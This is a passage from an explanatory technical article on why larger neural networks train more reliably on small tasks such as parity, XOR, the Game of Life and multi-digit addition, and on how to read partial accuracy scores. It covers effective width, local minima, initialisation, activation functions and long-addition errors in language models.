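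The full theorem covers only even $k$ and requires about $n^2 \log n$ times as many examples as this sketch. Edelman and colleagues have no proof for ordinary networks, which start with small random weights on every input, but their experiments showed similar effects of width with both kinds of starting weights. In their smaller tests, units that started with just two inputs worked best. With three relevant bits out of 50, about one such unit in 400 starts with two of them, so training has to find only the third.

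Extra width helps in this way only because training goes on to change the lucky units. In one well-known theory of very wide networks, the weights hardly move during training, so the network only learns how to combine a fixed set of random features. Edelman and colleagues point out that a network trained this way needs on the order of $n^k$ examples to learn parity, whatever its width.

Random starts also decide the outcome in modular addition, where sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses networks whose units represent numbers as waves. Each unit starts with a mixture of frequencies. If they all start equally strong, the frequency whose waves start closest to the right alignment always comes to dominate the unit. This result is proven, but the competition is between frequencies within one unit, so it doesn't establish that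 wider networks succeed more often.

### Effective width

Extra units add to a search only if they do something different from the existing ones. In the two-unit XOR network with inputs of 0 and 1, one unit computes ReLU$(a+b)$. A third unit that computes ReLU$(2a+2b)$ would always output twice as much and contribute nothing new. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, by Singh and colleagues, therefore measures a layer by its effective width. This is the smallest number of basic functions whose weighted sums can reproduce every unit's output to within a chosen error, so a hundred copies of one unit have an effective width of 1.

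Singh and colleagues compare the effective width needed to express a rule with the effective width needed to find it. Once the relevant bits are known, a number of units proportional to $k$ is enough. To find the bits from gradients with an error of $\tau$, the starting layer needs an effective width of about

$$n^{k-1}\tau^2 ,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on $k$. With 50 inputs and three relevant bits, $n^{k-1}$ is 2,500. A layer with too little diversity gives only weak signals, and the errors can cancel them completely. Two different parities then produce the same gradients, all zero, and training cannot tell them apart. More precise gradients reduce the diversity required, and if $\tau^2$ is as small as $1/n^{k-1}$, a few units are enough.

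XOR has only four possible inputs, so four numbers describe each unit's behaviour, and the effective width can never exceed four. A layer of 100 units is therefore no more diverse than a well-chosen layer of four. The other 96 only make it more likely that a random start includes the four that matter. Brutzkus and Globerson also prove that training gathers the units of a wide XOR network around a few directions, so a trained network can contain many near-duplicates even though its size was useful at the start.

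The analysis covers only shallow networks and, like the earlier parity bound, assumes worst-case errors. The $n^{k-1}\tau^2$ limit applies to a version of effective width that ignores the signs of the weights, which Singh and colleagues conjecture is the relevant version for typical training. For ordinary effective width, they prove only a weaker lower limit of about $n^{k-2}\tau^2$, which for three relevant bits grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $n^2$. Both limits show that finding a rule can require much more diversity than expressing it.

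### Fewer places to get stuck

The competing explanation concerns local minima, where training gets stuck. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) used one network of $k$ ReLU units to generate answers and trained another with $n$ units to match them. They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each pair of sizes up to 20 units and calculated the loss exactly over the whole distribution of inputs, so a shortage of examples did not affect the results. They also used a computer-assisted proof to verify that the runs they counted as stuck had stopped next to genuine local minima.

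| Units in the network that generates the answers | Stuck with the same number of units | Stuck with one extra unit | Stuck with two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not tested |

A network is easier to train when it has more units than the task needs. The first two columns show that a larger network is not easier to train if the task grows with it. The effect of one extra unit is also hard to explain as a second chance to find a solution. Two separate 19-unit networks would both get stuck about 87 per cent of the time, but a single 20-unit network got stuck only 49 per cent of the time. The extra unit must have helped the other 19 reach a solution.

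One way extra units can help is through splitting. A wider network can replace a unit with two half-strength copies without changing its answers, then adjust the copies' weights in different directions, which the smaller network can't do. If the loss falls along one of these new directions, a local minimum of the smaller network is no longer a local minimum in the wider one, and gradient descent can continue.

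The inputs and outputs in this experiment were real numbers, so the task was not discrete. A network with perpendicular weight vectors generated the correct outputs. Safran and Shamir found no local minima with two or more extra units, but they did not prove that none exist and suspected that larger networks might still have some.

For small tasks, the two explanations often describe the same failure. When two adding units in the minimal XOR network start on the same side, they leave one of the inputs uncovered, and gradient descent ends in a local minimum. A wider network is more likely to start with all inputs covered and less likely to get stuck. Sareen and colleagues prove more generally that extra width places more of the perfect solutions, measured by probability, near typical starting points. It also makes better-conditioned solutions available, meaning that the loss curves at more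 similar rates in different directions around them. Gradient descent moves faster there because the steepest direction no longer forces it to take tiny steps in all the others. In their experiments, wider networks did converge faster. *Overparametrization bends the landscape* (2025) discusses related work in which the curvature at a random starting point already contains information about where the good solutions are.

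### Following a lucky subnetwork

A more direct test of the search explanation is to remove a lucky subnetwork from a large network and train it alone. If the rest of the network mattered only as a source of candidates, the subnetwork should do about as well without it. Bebchuk and Shavit did this for Boolean rules such as "the answer is 1 if inputs 1 to 4 are all on, or inputs 5 to 8 are all on". Each group of inputs is a clause. Their design lets them read off how each hidden unit responds to each input. For example, a unit that detects a clause ends up with four positive weights on that clause's inputs.

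They compared several ways of using weights in the first layer, with 15 runs for each.

| First layer | Active weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 units, all connections | 256 | 70.7% |
| 32 units, random half of the connections | 256 | 73.6% |
| 32 units, chosen half of the connections | 256 | 76.7% |
| 32 units, all connections | 512 | 77.1% |

Bebchuk and Shavit chose the half in the third row by training the full 32-unit network, keeping the connections that mattered most and resetting them to their starting values. Trained alone, this subnetwork nearly matched the full network, as the search explanation predicts. The second row shows a separate benefit of more units. Spreading the same number of weights over twice as many units raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, about three standard errors. The extra units gave the network more places to build a detector for each clause.

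Before training, about 37 per cent of places in both the random and chosen halves were near-solutions, meaning that at most one of a clause's four weights had the wrong sign. Among the places that later became finished detectors, however, 69 per cent had started as near-solutions in the chosen half, compared with 55 per cent in the random half.

However, a good start did not guarantee that a detector would form. Units often began close to detecting several clauses, and training dropped some of these candidate detectors, mostly in the units that had the most. Candidates therefore compete with each other, which is another reason a count of subnetworks overestimates the number of independent tries. The retrained subnetwork also rebuilt only 53 per cent of the full network's detectors in the same units. So a lucky subnetwork is better described as a favourable set of starting points than as a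 finished circuit already present in the random weights.

These results measure average accuracy, not how often training finds a correct solution. Even the full network in this comparison scored only 77 per cent, so it had not learned the rule exactly. Finding the lucky subnetwork also required training the large network first. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claims to small networks that compute Boolean formulas.

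### Fitting the examples with the wrong rule

Width can affect whether a network finds weights that fit the task, and also which rule it learns when several rules fit the training examples. Brutzkus and Globerson studied the second effect with XOR detection, a larger version of XOR. The input is a list of pairs, each made of two values of −1 or 1, and the answer is positive if at least one pair has two equal values. The network applies the same filters to every pair and keeps each filter's strongest response. Four filters are enough to compute the rule, one for each possible pair.

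Suppose every positive training example contains all four kinds of pair, and every negative example contains both mixed kinds. A network can then fit the data by detecting only one of the two matching pairs, (−1, −1), because every positive example contains it. But it can miss new positive examples whose only matching pair is (1, 1). Brutzkus and Globerson prove that a four-filter network reaches zero training error with an incorrect rule at least about 69 per cent of the time. With 240 filters or more, the probability that the network learns a rule that is right on every possible input is more than 99 per cent. Small networks fail for the same reason as in XOR, since their random filters often leave one kind of pair uncovered, but here the training score doesn't reveal the failure.

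At any width, the network's answer depends only on which of the four kinds of pair appear, so it has just 15 cases to distinguish. The wide network's advantage therefore doesn't come from an ability to express more complicated rules.

The proof needs unusual training data and, for the wide network, a stricter loss than normal. Brutzkus and Globerson also ran experiments with 12 random training examples, where only half of the positive ones could be expected to contain all four kinds of pair. They trained 100 networks at each width. With four filters, 62 networks reached zero training error, and with 20 filters, all 100 did. Wider networks also made fewer errors on new inputs, even among networks with zero training error.

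How much this matters depends on the data. If 98 per cent of positive and negative examples contain every kind of pair they can, the wide network needs at most two examples to get the error below 0.5 per cent with about 95 per cent confidence, while the four-filter network needs at least 129. If the share is 70 per cent or less, the theorem doesn't guarantee the wide network an advantage, because ordinary examples are more likely to expose the incomplete rule.

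Large networks may also learn good rules because they are biased towards simple ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using functions of seven bits. Such a function has 128 possible inputs, and there are $2^{128}$ different functions. They drew random weights 100 million times for a network with 10 layers of 40 units and recorded which function each set of weights computed. Even before any training, functions with short descriptions appeared far more often than complicated ones.

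They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. Choosing at random among all the functions that fit the training half would do no better than guessing on the other half, but the networks did much better when the target function was simple. To check that the preference for simplicity was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by using larger initial random weights in tanh networks, which use a smooth S-shaped function in place of ReLU. These networks still fitted the training half perfectly but made many more errors on the other half when the target function was simple.

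This is good evidence that the preference exists and helps, but all these networks were the same size, so the experiment doesn't show that the preference grows with width. It also tests only which rule a network ends up with after fitting the training data, and most minimal Game of Life networks never fitted theirs. In XOR detection, a preference for simplicity probably doesn't explain the effect of width. The incomplete rule that small networks learn is about as simple as the correct one, and wide networks avoid it because their filters cover all four kinds of pair from the start.

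## When does a larger network fail to help, and what helps instead?

Extra width raised the success rate in most experiments on parity and the Game of Life, but it doesn't always help, and other remedies usually take less computation. On a small parity task, once the layer became too diverse, the fastest runs fitted their training examples sooner but took longer to learn the rule. On the Game of Life, networks with the minimum number of filters succeeded in every run after researchers replaced the ReLU.

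### Fitting sooner and learning later

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* predicts a trade-off between training time and effective width, the number of functionally different directions among a layer's units. A layer with little diversity needs precise gradients before they reveal the relevant bits. Averaging over $N$ new examples reduces the gradient's error $\tau$ to about $1/\sqrt{N}$. Putting $\tau^2 = 1/N$ into the earlier limit of $n^{k-1}\tau^2$ gives

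$$R \times N \approx n^{k-1},$$

where $R$ is the effective width, $n$ the number of input bits and $k$ the number of relevant ones. If every training step adds a similar amount of new information, effective width multiplied by training time should also have a minimum of about this size. With ten bits, three of them relevant, the minimum is about 100, ignoring constant factors. An effective width of 5 would then need four times as many steps as an effective width of 20. The calculation assumes that the layer barely changes while the evidence builds up, which Singh and colleagues treat as an approximation.

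They first tested how the minimum grows with the number of inputs, using 5, 7, 9 and 11 bits with three relevant ones. For each run, they added up the effective width at every step until the network reached a set accuracy. The totals grew roughly in proportion to $n^2$, as predicted. From 5 to 11 bits, $n^2$ grows by a factor of 4.8 and the number of possible three-bit subsets by a factor of 16.5, so the result favours growth with $n^2$ over growth with the number of subsets. But the range of sizes is small, and their estimate of effective width is an upper bound that may be too high.

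The second test used ten bits and measured the time to reach 90 per cent accuracy. On training examples, the fastest runs followed the prediction, with times getting proportionally shorter as effective width increased. On test examples, the shortest times also fell at first, but rose again beyond a certain effective width. Runs with stronger weight decay stayed closest to the predicted minimum.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the last layer learns too quickly. A very diverse first layer lets the last layer fit the training examples before the first layer has found the relevant bits. The errors that drive changes in the first layer are then small. They expect this to begin when the effective width is about equal to the number of examples, because below that width a premature fit requires very large output weights. The U-shaped curve is consistent with this hypothesis but doesn't test it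 directly.

### Why another study found no such limit

In the parity experiments of Edelman and colleagues, by contrast, wider networks always learned the rule in less time. Several differences in method could explain the disagreement, but the error threshold can't, because it was 10 per cent in both studies.

The most basic difference between these studies is what "width" means. Edelman and colleagues changed the number of units from 10 to 100,000. Singh and colleagues varied the weight decay and the scale of the starting weights in their ten-bit runs, then measured each run's effective width. Effective width depended strongly on the starting scale, which can also affect learning in other ways. In the seven-bit experiments of Mingard and colleagues, tanh networks with larger starting weights still fitted their training data but made more errors on simple rules. Large starting weights may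 therefore cause part of the U-shaped curve, and adding units would not reproduce that part.

Edelman and colleagues limited the scale of the starting weights. With 50 inputs, each first-layer weight started between −0.14 and 0.14 at every width, and the output weights started smaller in wider networks. They also used the same weight decay throughout. In the usual implementation, their settings shrink every weight by 0.1 per cent per update, so a weight halves in about 700 updates if the gradient no longer supports it. Runs lasted up to 100,000 updates, which left plenty of time for a network to memorise its examples, lose that solution and find the rule.

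Their settings may also have favoured wide networks. They picked the learning rate and weight decay that made a network of 10,000 units converge fastest, then used them at every width. Narrow networks might have done better with settings tuned for them.

The difference in the amount of data is a weaker explanation. Ten bits allow only 1,024 different inputs, and a gap between training and test accuracy suggests that the network was trained repeatedly on a limited set of them. Edelman and colleagues also used limited sets, and some of their networks had far more units than examples without visible harm. Either the effective width of those networks was much lower than their number of units, or weight decay prevented the problem.

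Differences in weight decay and the scale of the starting weights most plausibly explain the disagreement. The two results are compatible if adding units helps only when the starting weights are moderate and weight decay keeps removing memorised solutions. Varying the number of units, the starting scale and the weight decay separately on one parity task would show which of them matters.

### Why width is no use if the features stay fixed

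The extreme case of a fast last layer is a network whose first layer doesn't change at all. Suppose the output weights start at zero and only they are trained, on $m$ examples. Every update adds some multiple of the hidden units' responses to those examples, so the trained network always has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\,K(x_i, x),$$

where $K(x_i,x)$ measures how similarly the hidden units respond to the training input $x_i$ and the new input $x$. The correct answers affect only the $m$ numbers $c_i$. The network is therefore a mixture of $m$ functions that were fixed before it saw any answers.

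Different parities are uncorrelated, so $m$ functions can account for only a limited part of them. Averaged over all possible choices of relevant bits, the share of a parity that such a mixture can reproduce is at most

$$\frac{m}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

With 50 bits, three of them relevant, there are 19,600 possible parities, and 1,000 examples is about 5 per cent of that number. The squared error on a typical parity is then at least about 95 per cent of the error from always answering zero. Adding a million units changes $K$ but not the number of examples, $m$, so it can't lower this minimum. Cutting the error to half that of always answering zero takes at least 9,800 examples for a typical parity.

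The same reasoning explains why very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training need on the order of $n^k$ examples to learn the parity of $k$ out of $n$ bits. Ten bits have only 120 subsets of three, so the limit is much less severe here. Longer inputs would be a harder test of how a premature fit affects learning.

### Model size and long addition

Language models have billions of weights, while people have written an adder for ten-digit numbers with only 10. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested whether such large models add reliably. They used GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, and Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro both with and without code execution. Each model was given 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and told to write only the answer. The scoring was lenient,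 since a response passed if any number in it was the correct sum.

Bigger models generally did better, but the accuracy of every model without code execution fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers got longer. Most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The version with code execution usually wrote a short Python script, and its few errors came from not using the script or from miscopying the result. The comparison by size is rough because the developers of most of these models have not published the number of weights.

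Most errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model added the numbers as if one had shifted by one or more digits. In a close carry error, it carried from a column that adds up to 9 or failed to carry from one that adds up to 10. These two kinds made up 92.4 per cent of errors for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9 per cent for GPT-5.

Errors on close carries were roughly independent of each other. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, it gets all $n$ of them right with probability $(1-p)^n$. With random digits, 19 per cent of columns add up to 9 or 10, so a 100-digit sum has about 19 close carries. A model that gets 1 per cent of close carries wrong would get about 83 per cent of these sums right, even if it made no other mistakes. To reach 99 per cent, it would need an error rate of about 0.05 per cent per close carry.

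This explains how a larger model can be more accurate but still unreliable. With a lower $p$, accuracy starts to fall at longer numbers, but it still falls with length unless $p$ is zero. The formula fitted Gemma 3 27B best. Several other models made fewer errors at the last close carry than the formula predicts, so their errors were not fully independent.

How the models receive numbers also affected their accuracy. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, which leaves one or two digits at the end unless the length is a multiple of three. It was significantly more accurate when no digits were left over. Models that read every digit separately made more misalignment errors overall, so reading digits that way is not an obvious fix.

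The 62-parameter adder from the AdderBoard contest handles only ten-digit sums in an input format chosen for it, so it can't replace a language model. Still, it shows that the large models are not limited by a shortage of weights. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and their error rates may not apply to later ones.

Reusing weights did not make up for a network's minimal size in Bibin and Dereventsov's Game of Life experiments. The multi-step game repeats one rule for every step, and addition repeats one short procedure for every column. Such tasks seem to suit a small network that runs several times on its own output. In the Game of Life experiments, this design needs 23 weights for any number of steps, while a stack of separate copies needs 23 per step. Neither design learned to predict three or more steps.

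### Choosing the training boards

Springer and Kenyon also trained networks on boards with a fixed share of live cells, using 128 networks for each share. At 35 per cent live cells, the minimal network's success rate was 14 per cent, up from 4.7 per cent on boards with every possible share. This was about twice the rate at 40 per cent live cells and three times the rate at 30 per cent. Networks with twice as many filters also did much better at 35 and 40 per cent live cells.

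Springer and Kenyon suggest that the best training boards are those that leave the most cells alive after one step. If a share $d$ of cells is alive, a cell away from the edge is alive after the step with probability

$$56\,d^3(1-d)^5 + 28\,d^3(1-d)^6 .$$

The first term covers cells with three live neighbours, and the second covers live cells with two live neighbours. The total peaks at about 37 per cent when $d$ is near 0.36. Edge cells have fewer neighbours, which moves the peak on a 32 by 32 board to $d = 0.38$, the value Springer and Kenyon report.

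At densities of 10 or 70 per cent, only about 5 per cent of cells are alive after the step. The average over all densities is 14 per cent, so a network that always answers "dead" gets about 86 per cent of cells right. Some of the larger networks ended up predicting that every cell would be dead. Training on boards near the best density makes that answer much less accurate and gives the network more examples of the cases that keep cells alive.

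The size of the improvement is uncertain. Springer and Kenyon tested 35 densities and highlighted the best, which tends to exaggerate a peak. In a group of 128, a 14 per cent success rate is about 18 successes and half that rate is about nine, a difference of less than two standard errors. Ahmed and Davis did not find the same sharp peak. Their ReLU networks with twice the filters did best at 40 and 60 per cent live cells, with 5 successes out of 16 at each density. The best density also varied with the type of unit.

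Bibin and Dereventsov replaced random boards with a single board they designed by hand. The rule depends only on a cell's state and its number of live neighbours, so the 512 possible 3 × 3 windows reduce to 18 cases. They filled a 32 × 32 board with patterns they considered important, then mirrored it in both directions to make a 64 × 64 board. The mirroring encourages symmetric filters, which suit a rule that ignores where the live neighbours are.

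They compared this board with new random boards for ten optimisers, using minimal one-step networks with tanh units in the first layer. The average success rate rose from 75 per cent with random boards to 86 per cent with this board. It rose from 60 to 95 per cent with ordinary gradient descent plus momentum, which carries over part of each previous update, and from 89 to 96 per cent with Adam, the optimiser used in most of the Game of Life experiments.

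In two of these ten results, the success rate was lower on the designed board. It fell from 92 to 69 per cent with Adafactor and from 89 to 82 per cent with RMSprop, which contradicts Bibin and Dereventsov's statement that the advantage holds regardless of the optimiser. Training was also slower on the designed board for half of the optimisers. With AdamW, for example, the success rate rose from 89 to 99 per cent, but training took 8,992 passes on average instead of 313. A carefully chosen board can therefore improve a minimal network's chances, but the benefit depends on the rest of the training procedure.

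### Changing the activation function

A unit's activation function is the function it applies to its weighted sum. Ahmed and Davis suspected that the ReLU is poorly suited to the Game of Life, because its output never falls as its input rises, while the rule's output must be 0 for few neighbours, 1 for two or three, and 0 again for more. They kept the layers of the minimal one-step network and changed only the activation function. Their main candidate was a second-degree polynomial, $w_0 + w_1x + w_2x^2$, whose coefficients the network learns.

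| Activation function | Trained parameters | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, learned coefficients | 34 | 128 of 128 |
| Polynomial, fixed coefficients | 25 | 78% of 128 |
| ReLU with a learned slope for negative sums | 28 | 124 of 128 |
| ReLU with a fixed slope of 0.25 for negative sums | 25 | 59% of 128 |
| Square, $x^2$ | 25 | 15 of 16 |
| SiLU, a smooth curve with a slight dip below zero | 25 | 15 of 16 |
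| Absolute value | 25 | 8 of 16 |
| Sigmoid | 25 | 0 of 16 |
| Tanh | 25 | 0 of 16 |
| ReLU | 25 | 0 of 16 |

A parabola suits this rule because a single filter followed by a square can separate the cells that should be alive from the rest. Let $s$ be the number of live neighbours, $c$ the state of the cell and $u = s + c/2$. The cells that should be alive are dead cells with three live neighbours, where $u = 3$, and live cells with two or three, where $u$ is 2.5 or 3.5. For these cells, $(u-3)^2$ is at most 0.25, while for every other cell it is at least 1. The remaining layers only have to apply a threshold between these two values.

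The activation function also changes the minimum size of the network. The first layer needs two filters if the network uses ReLUs, but only one if it can square a sum. The two-filter polynomial network therefore has one more filter in that layer than the rule requires. Its perfect record shows that a well-chosen activation function makes a very small network reliable, but not that a network with no spare filters would be equally reliable.

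The ability to bend back down is only part of the explanation. A ReLU with a fixed slope of 0.25 for negative sums never bends back, yet it succeeded in 59 per cent of runs. A likely reason is that an ordinary ReLU receives no gradient when its sum is negative, so a badly placed filter may never recover. Even a modest slope provides a gradient in that case.

The rest of the design also matters. The tanh networks of Ahmed and Davis failed in all 16 runs, while those of Bibin and Dereventsov succeeded 89 per cent of the time with the same optimiser and random boards. Bibin and Dereventsov used tanh only in the first layer, had no sigmoid at the end, and trained on boards with 38 per cent live cells instead of 50. A ranking of activation functions from one set-up may therefore not apply to another.

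Extra width did little for the polynomial network because there was little left to improve. Ahmed and Davis repeated the test with 16 runs at each of many densities. When they doubled the filters, the number of successful runs fell from 15 to 11 at 35 per cent live cells and from 12 to 9 at 90 per cent. At two other densities, the wider network fixed a few failures. These differences are small enough to be chance. Every type of network they compared failed at 95 per cent live cells, where most training batches have no live cells after the step, and doubling the filters did not help.

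Ahmed and Davis counted a run as successful, and stopped training, once the network got every cell right on 304 test boards for two updates in a row. This test is demanding but not exhaustive. Running the finished networks on all 512 windows would show whether each one had learned the complete rule.

### Starting with fewer connections

For sparse parity, the main substitute for extra data is different starting weights. Edelman and colleagues compared ordinary starts, where every unit has a small weight on every input, with sparse starts, where each unit has a non-zero weight on only two. Training could still change all the weights. Networks with sparse starts learned from fewer examples and in fewer updates. Wide networks could also learn some problems with long inputs that they couldn't learn from ordinary starts. The puzzling drops in success with more data became less common but didn't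 disappear.

A sparse start helps most when there are many units, because few of them start with all their non-zero weights on relevant inputs. Edelman and colleagues show that starting each unit with $s$ non-zero weights, where $s$ is less than $k$, can reduce the number of examples by a factor of about $n^s$, but the width must grow by the same factor. Their proof covers only one training step and even values of $s$ and $k$. It shows that part of the network approximates parity, not that the whole network learns it.

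Researchers also tested how small a network could be if it started with the right weights. They trained a network of 100 units with sparse initial weights on a problem with 50 inputs, five of them relevant, then kept only the five units with the largest weights. Five ReLU units are just enough to compute the parity of five bits. The researchers reset these units to their original weights and retrained them with different seeds, and the error fell quickly. Most five-unit networks with new random weights did not make this progress. The small network could therefore learn the task, but finding its starting weights had required a network 20 times as wide.

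Sparse starts suit parity because only a few inputs matter. Edelman and colleagues also tried sparse starts on 16 real datasets in table form, such as credit records, where many columns may be irrelevant. Wider networks almost always did better, while sparse starts helped on only some datasets, most clearly when there were few training examples.

### What each remedy costs

For the one-step Game of Life, the average number of weights trained per working network allows a comparison of these remedies with extra width.

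| Network and training | Weights | Success rate | Weights per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal ReLU, all densities (Springer and Kenyon) | 25 | 4.7% | 533 |
| Minimal ReLU, 35% live cells (Springer and Kenyon) | 25 | 14% | 179 |
| Three times the filters, all densities (Springer and Kenyon) | 85 | just over 50% | under 170 |
| Minimal ReLU, 38% live cells, different loss (Bibin and Dereventsov) | 23 | 24% | 96 |
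| Learned polynomial (Ahmed and Davis) | 34 | 100% | 34 |
| Minimal tanh, 38% live cells (Bibin and Dereventsov) | 23 | 89% | 26 |

By this measure, choosing better boards helped about as much as tripling the filters, and using a suitable activation function helped several times more. The comparison is approximate because the studies used different losses and tests, and it doesn't account for how long each network trained.

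The remedies that take less compute than extra width all depend on knowing something about the answer. A parabola helps because the rule accepts a narrow range of neighbour counts, a mirrored board helps because the rule is symmetric, and a sparse start helps because few inputs matter. Extra width requires no such knowledge, so it is a sensible default for an unfamiliar task. It can make up for a poor match between network and task when the network only needs more chances at a good start, as in the one-step Game of Life. It can't when the features stay fixed. In long addition, larger networks made fewer errors but still made some.

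Neither extra filters nor better boards made networks reliable at predicting three or more steps of the Game of Life. Ahmed and Davis tested their polynomial on only one step, so its success may not carry over to longer predictions.

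## What does it mean when sixty percent of the outputs are correct?

A network that gets 60 per cent of its outputs right may solve 60 per cent of inputs completely, or it may do worse than a program that always gives the same answer. The score means little unless we also know what a trivial guesser would score, which outputs are right, and whether errors tend to fall in the same answers.

Three hypothetical networks each answer with ten digits and get 60 per cent of the digits right.

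| How the network reaches 60% of digits | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| Each digit is right 60% of the time, independently of the others | 0.6% |
| Six positions are always right and four are always wrong | 0% |
| 60% of inputs get ten right digits and the rest get none | 60% |

If a network gets each digit right 60 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten digits right with probability $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6 per cent. For answers with eight outputs, the probability is $0.6^8$, or 1.7 per cent. A network that always gets the same six digits right and the other four wrong never gives a fully correct answer, but anyone who knows which six are right can trust them.

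In general, if the average per-output accuracy over $m$ outputs is $a$, the whole-answer accuracy $w$ must satisfy

$$\max\bigl(0,\;1-m(1-a)\bigr) \le w \le a .$$

If each answer has ten outputs and 60 per cent of all outputs are correct, the share of answers with every output correct can be anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent. It is highest when the errors are concentrated in as few answers as possible and lowest when they are spread over as many as possible. If 99 per cent of outputs are correct, the range is 90 to 99 per cent.

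A score of 60 per cent may also be an average over several seeds. If six runs are perfect and four get nothing right, the average is 60 per cent, even though no single network is 60 per cent correct.

### What a guesser would score

Suppose a network knows a share $s$ of the outputs and guesses the rest, and a guess is right with probability $g$. Its score is $a = s + (1-s)g$, so

$$s = \frac{a-g}{1-g} .$$

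A score of 60 per cent corresponds to knowing 56 per cent of the outputs if they are decimal digits, where a guess is right one time in ten, but only 20 per cent if they are bits, where a guess is right half the time. Real networks can have partial knowledge of an output, so the formula is useful for comparing scores on different tasks but does not measure what a network has learned.

In parity, a score of 60 per cent could come from memorising a fifth of the inputs and guessing the rest, because $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. With ten input bits, a fifth is about 205 of the 1,024 inputs. Testing the network on inputs left out of training would expose the memorisation, because it would score about 50 per cent on them. A score of 60 per cent can't mean that the network has found 60 per cent of the relevant bits. A network that ignores even one relevant bit scores exactly 50 per cent over all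 inputs, because flipping that bit reverses the correct answer but leaves the network's answer unchanged.

If a network scores clearly above 50 per cent on parity with unseen inputs, it must be using every relevant bit, but it may combine them wrongly. For example, with three relevant bits, the rule "answer 1 if at most one of them is on" is right for six of the eight settings, or 75 per cent. Whether 60 per cent is clearly above chance depends on the number of test inputs. On 100 inputs, a guesser's score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so 60 per cent is only two standard errors above chance, while on 10,000 inputs it is 20 standard errors above.

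XOR is parity on two bits. It has four possible inputs, so a network can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. In one informal set of experiments, researchers trained networks with two hidden sigmoid units, but the networks kept stopping at 75 per cent, or three of the four rows of the truth table. The researchers then trained 100 networks and grouped them by their final weights. The networks in the largest group scored 75 per cent and had all learned roughly the same function. Both hidden units and the output unit behaved like NOR gates, which output 1 only if both inputs are 0.

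If both hidden units compute NOR of the two input bits, the output unit inverts them and produces OR. OR differs from XOR only when both bits are 1, so the network scores 75 per cent. A single unit with no hidden layer can compute OR, so these networks had gained nothing from their hidden layer, even though their score was halfway between guessing and perfect. When the researchers added a third hidden unit, their first run reached 100 per cent. They guessed that the extra unit let training get around ridges in the loss, but also suspected that poor starting weights had trapped the smaller networks.

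For the Game of Life, the simplest guesser always answers "dead". Springer and Kenyon drew the share of live cells on each board evenly between 0 and 1, which makes every count of live cells within a small group equally likely. A cell's eight neighbours have nine possible counts, so exactly three are alive with probability 1/9. The other way for a cell to be alive after the step is to be alive already and have two live neighbours. The window of nine cells must then contain three live cells, with probability 1/10, and the centre must be one of them, with probability 1/3. Ignoring edges, the share of cells alive after one step is

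$$\frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{30} = \frac{13}{90},$$

and always answering "dead" is right for 77/90 of cells, which is the earlier figure of about 86 per cent.

This baseline depends on the density of live cells on the starting boards. It is lowest, at about 63 per cent, at the density that leaves the most cells alive after one step. A one-step Game of Life network that scored 60 per cent would therefore do worse than the baseline at every density.

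The loss can show how confident a network is in its wrong answers, which accuracy does not measure. Springer and Kenyon report that networks which ended up predicting every cell dead had a cross-entropy loss well over 1. A network that gave every cell a 14 per cent chance of being alive would also predict "dead" everywhere and get 86 per cent of cells right, but its loss would be only about 0.41. A loss of 1 with the all-dead answer means that the network typically gives live cells about a one in a thousand chance of being alive, so these networks were nearly certain of a wrong answer.

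### An adder that never carries

A network that adds incorrectly can still get a respectable share of the bits right. Suppose it adds two random eight-bit numbers one column at a time and ignores every carry. For 5 + 3, or 00000101 + 00000011, it outputs 00000110, which is 6. The correct answer is 8, or 00001000, so five of the eight bits match.

Number the bits from $i = 0$ on the right and let $c_i$ be the probability that a carry enters bit $i$. A column produces a carry if both its bits are 1, with probability 1/4. If exactly one of them is 1, with probability 1/2, it passes on any carry that it receives. Hence

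$$c_0 = 0, \qquad c_{i+1} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{c_i}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c_i = \frac{1-2^{-i}}{2} .$$

The adder gets bit $i$ right exactly when no carry enters it, so its accuracy there is

$$1 - c_i = \frac{1+2^{-i}}{2} .$$

Accuracy is 100 per cent for the rightmost bit, 75 per cent for the next and 62.5 per cent for the third, and it falls to 50.4 per cent for the eighth. The average over the eight bits is 62.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

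The whole answer (leaving out the ninth bit, which holds any final carry) is right only if none of the seven lower columns contains two 1s. This happens with probability $(3/4)^7$, or about 13 per cent. If errors at the eight positions were independent and each position kept its own accuracy, only 1.8 per cent of whole answers would be right. The actual figure is about seven times higher because errors tend to occur in the same sums. When no carry enters a bit, there is a three in four chance that none enters the next bit either.

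The overall score of 62.5 per cent doesn't show any of this, and a network that got every bit right 62.5 per cent of the time would have the same score. The difference shows up when sums that need a carry are scored separately from those that don't. The carry-free adder gets every sum that needs a carry wrong and all the others right.

### Whether errors fall together

Whole-answer scores also depend on how token errors are related. If each of $l$ tokens had an independent chance $r$ of being wrong, whole-answer accuracy would be $(1-r)^l$. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) examined how accuracy falls as tasks get longer and found that this formula does not fit the data well.

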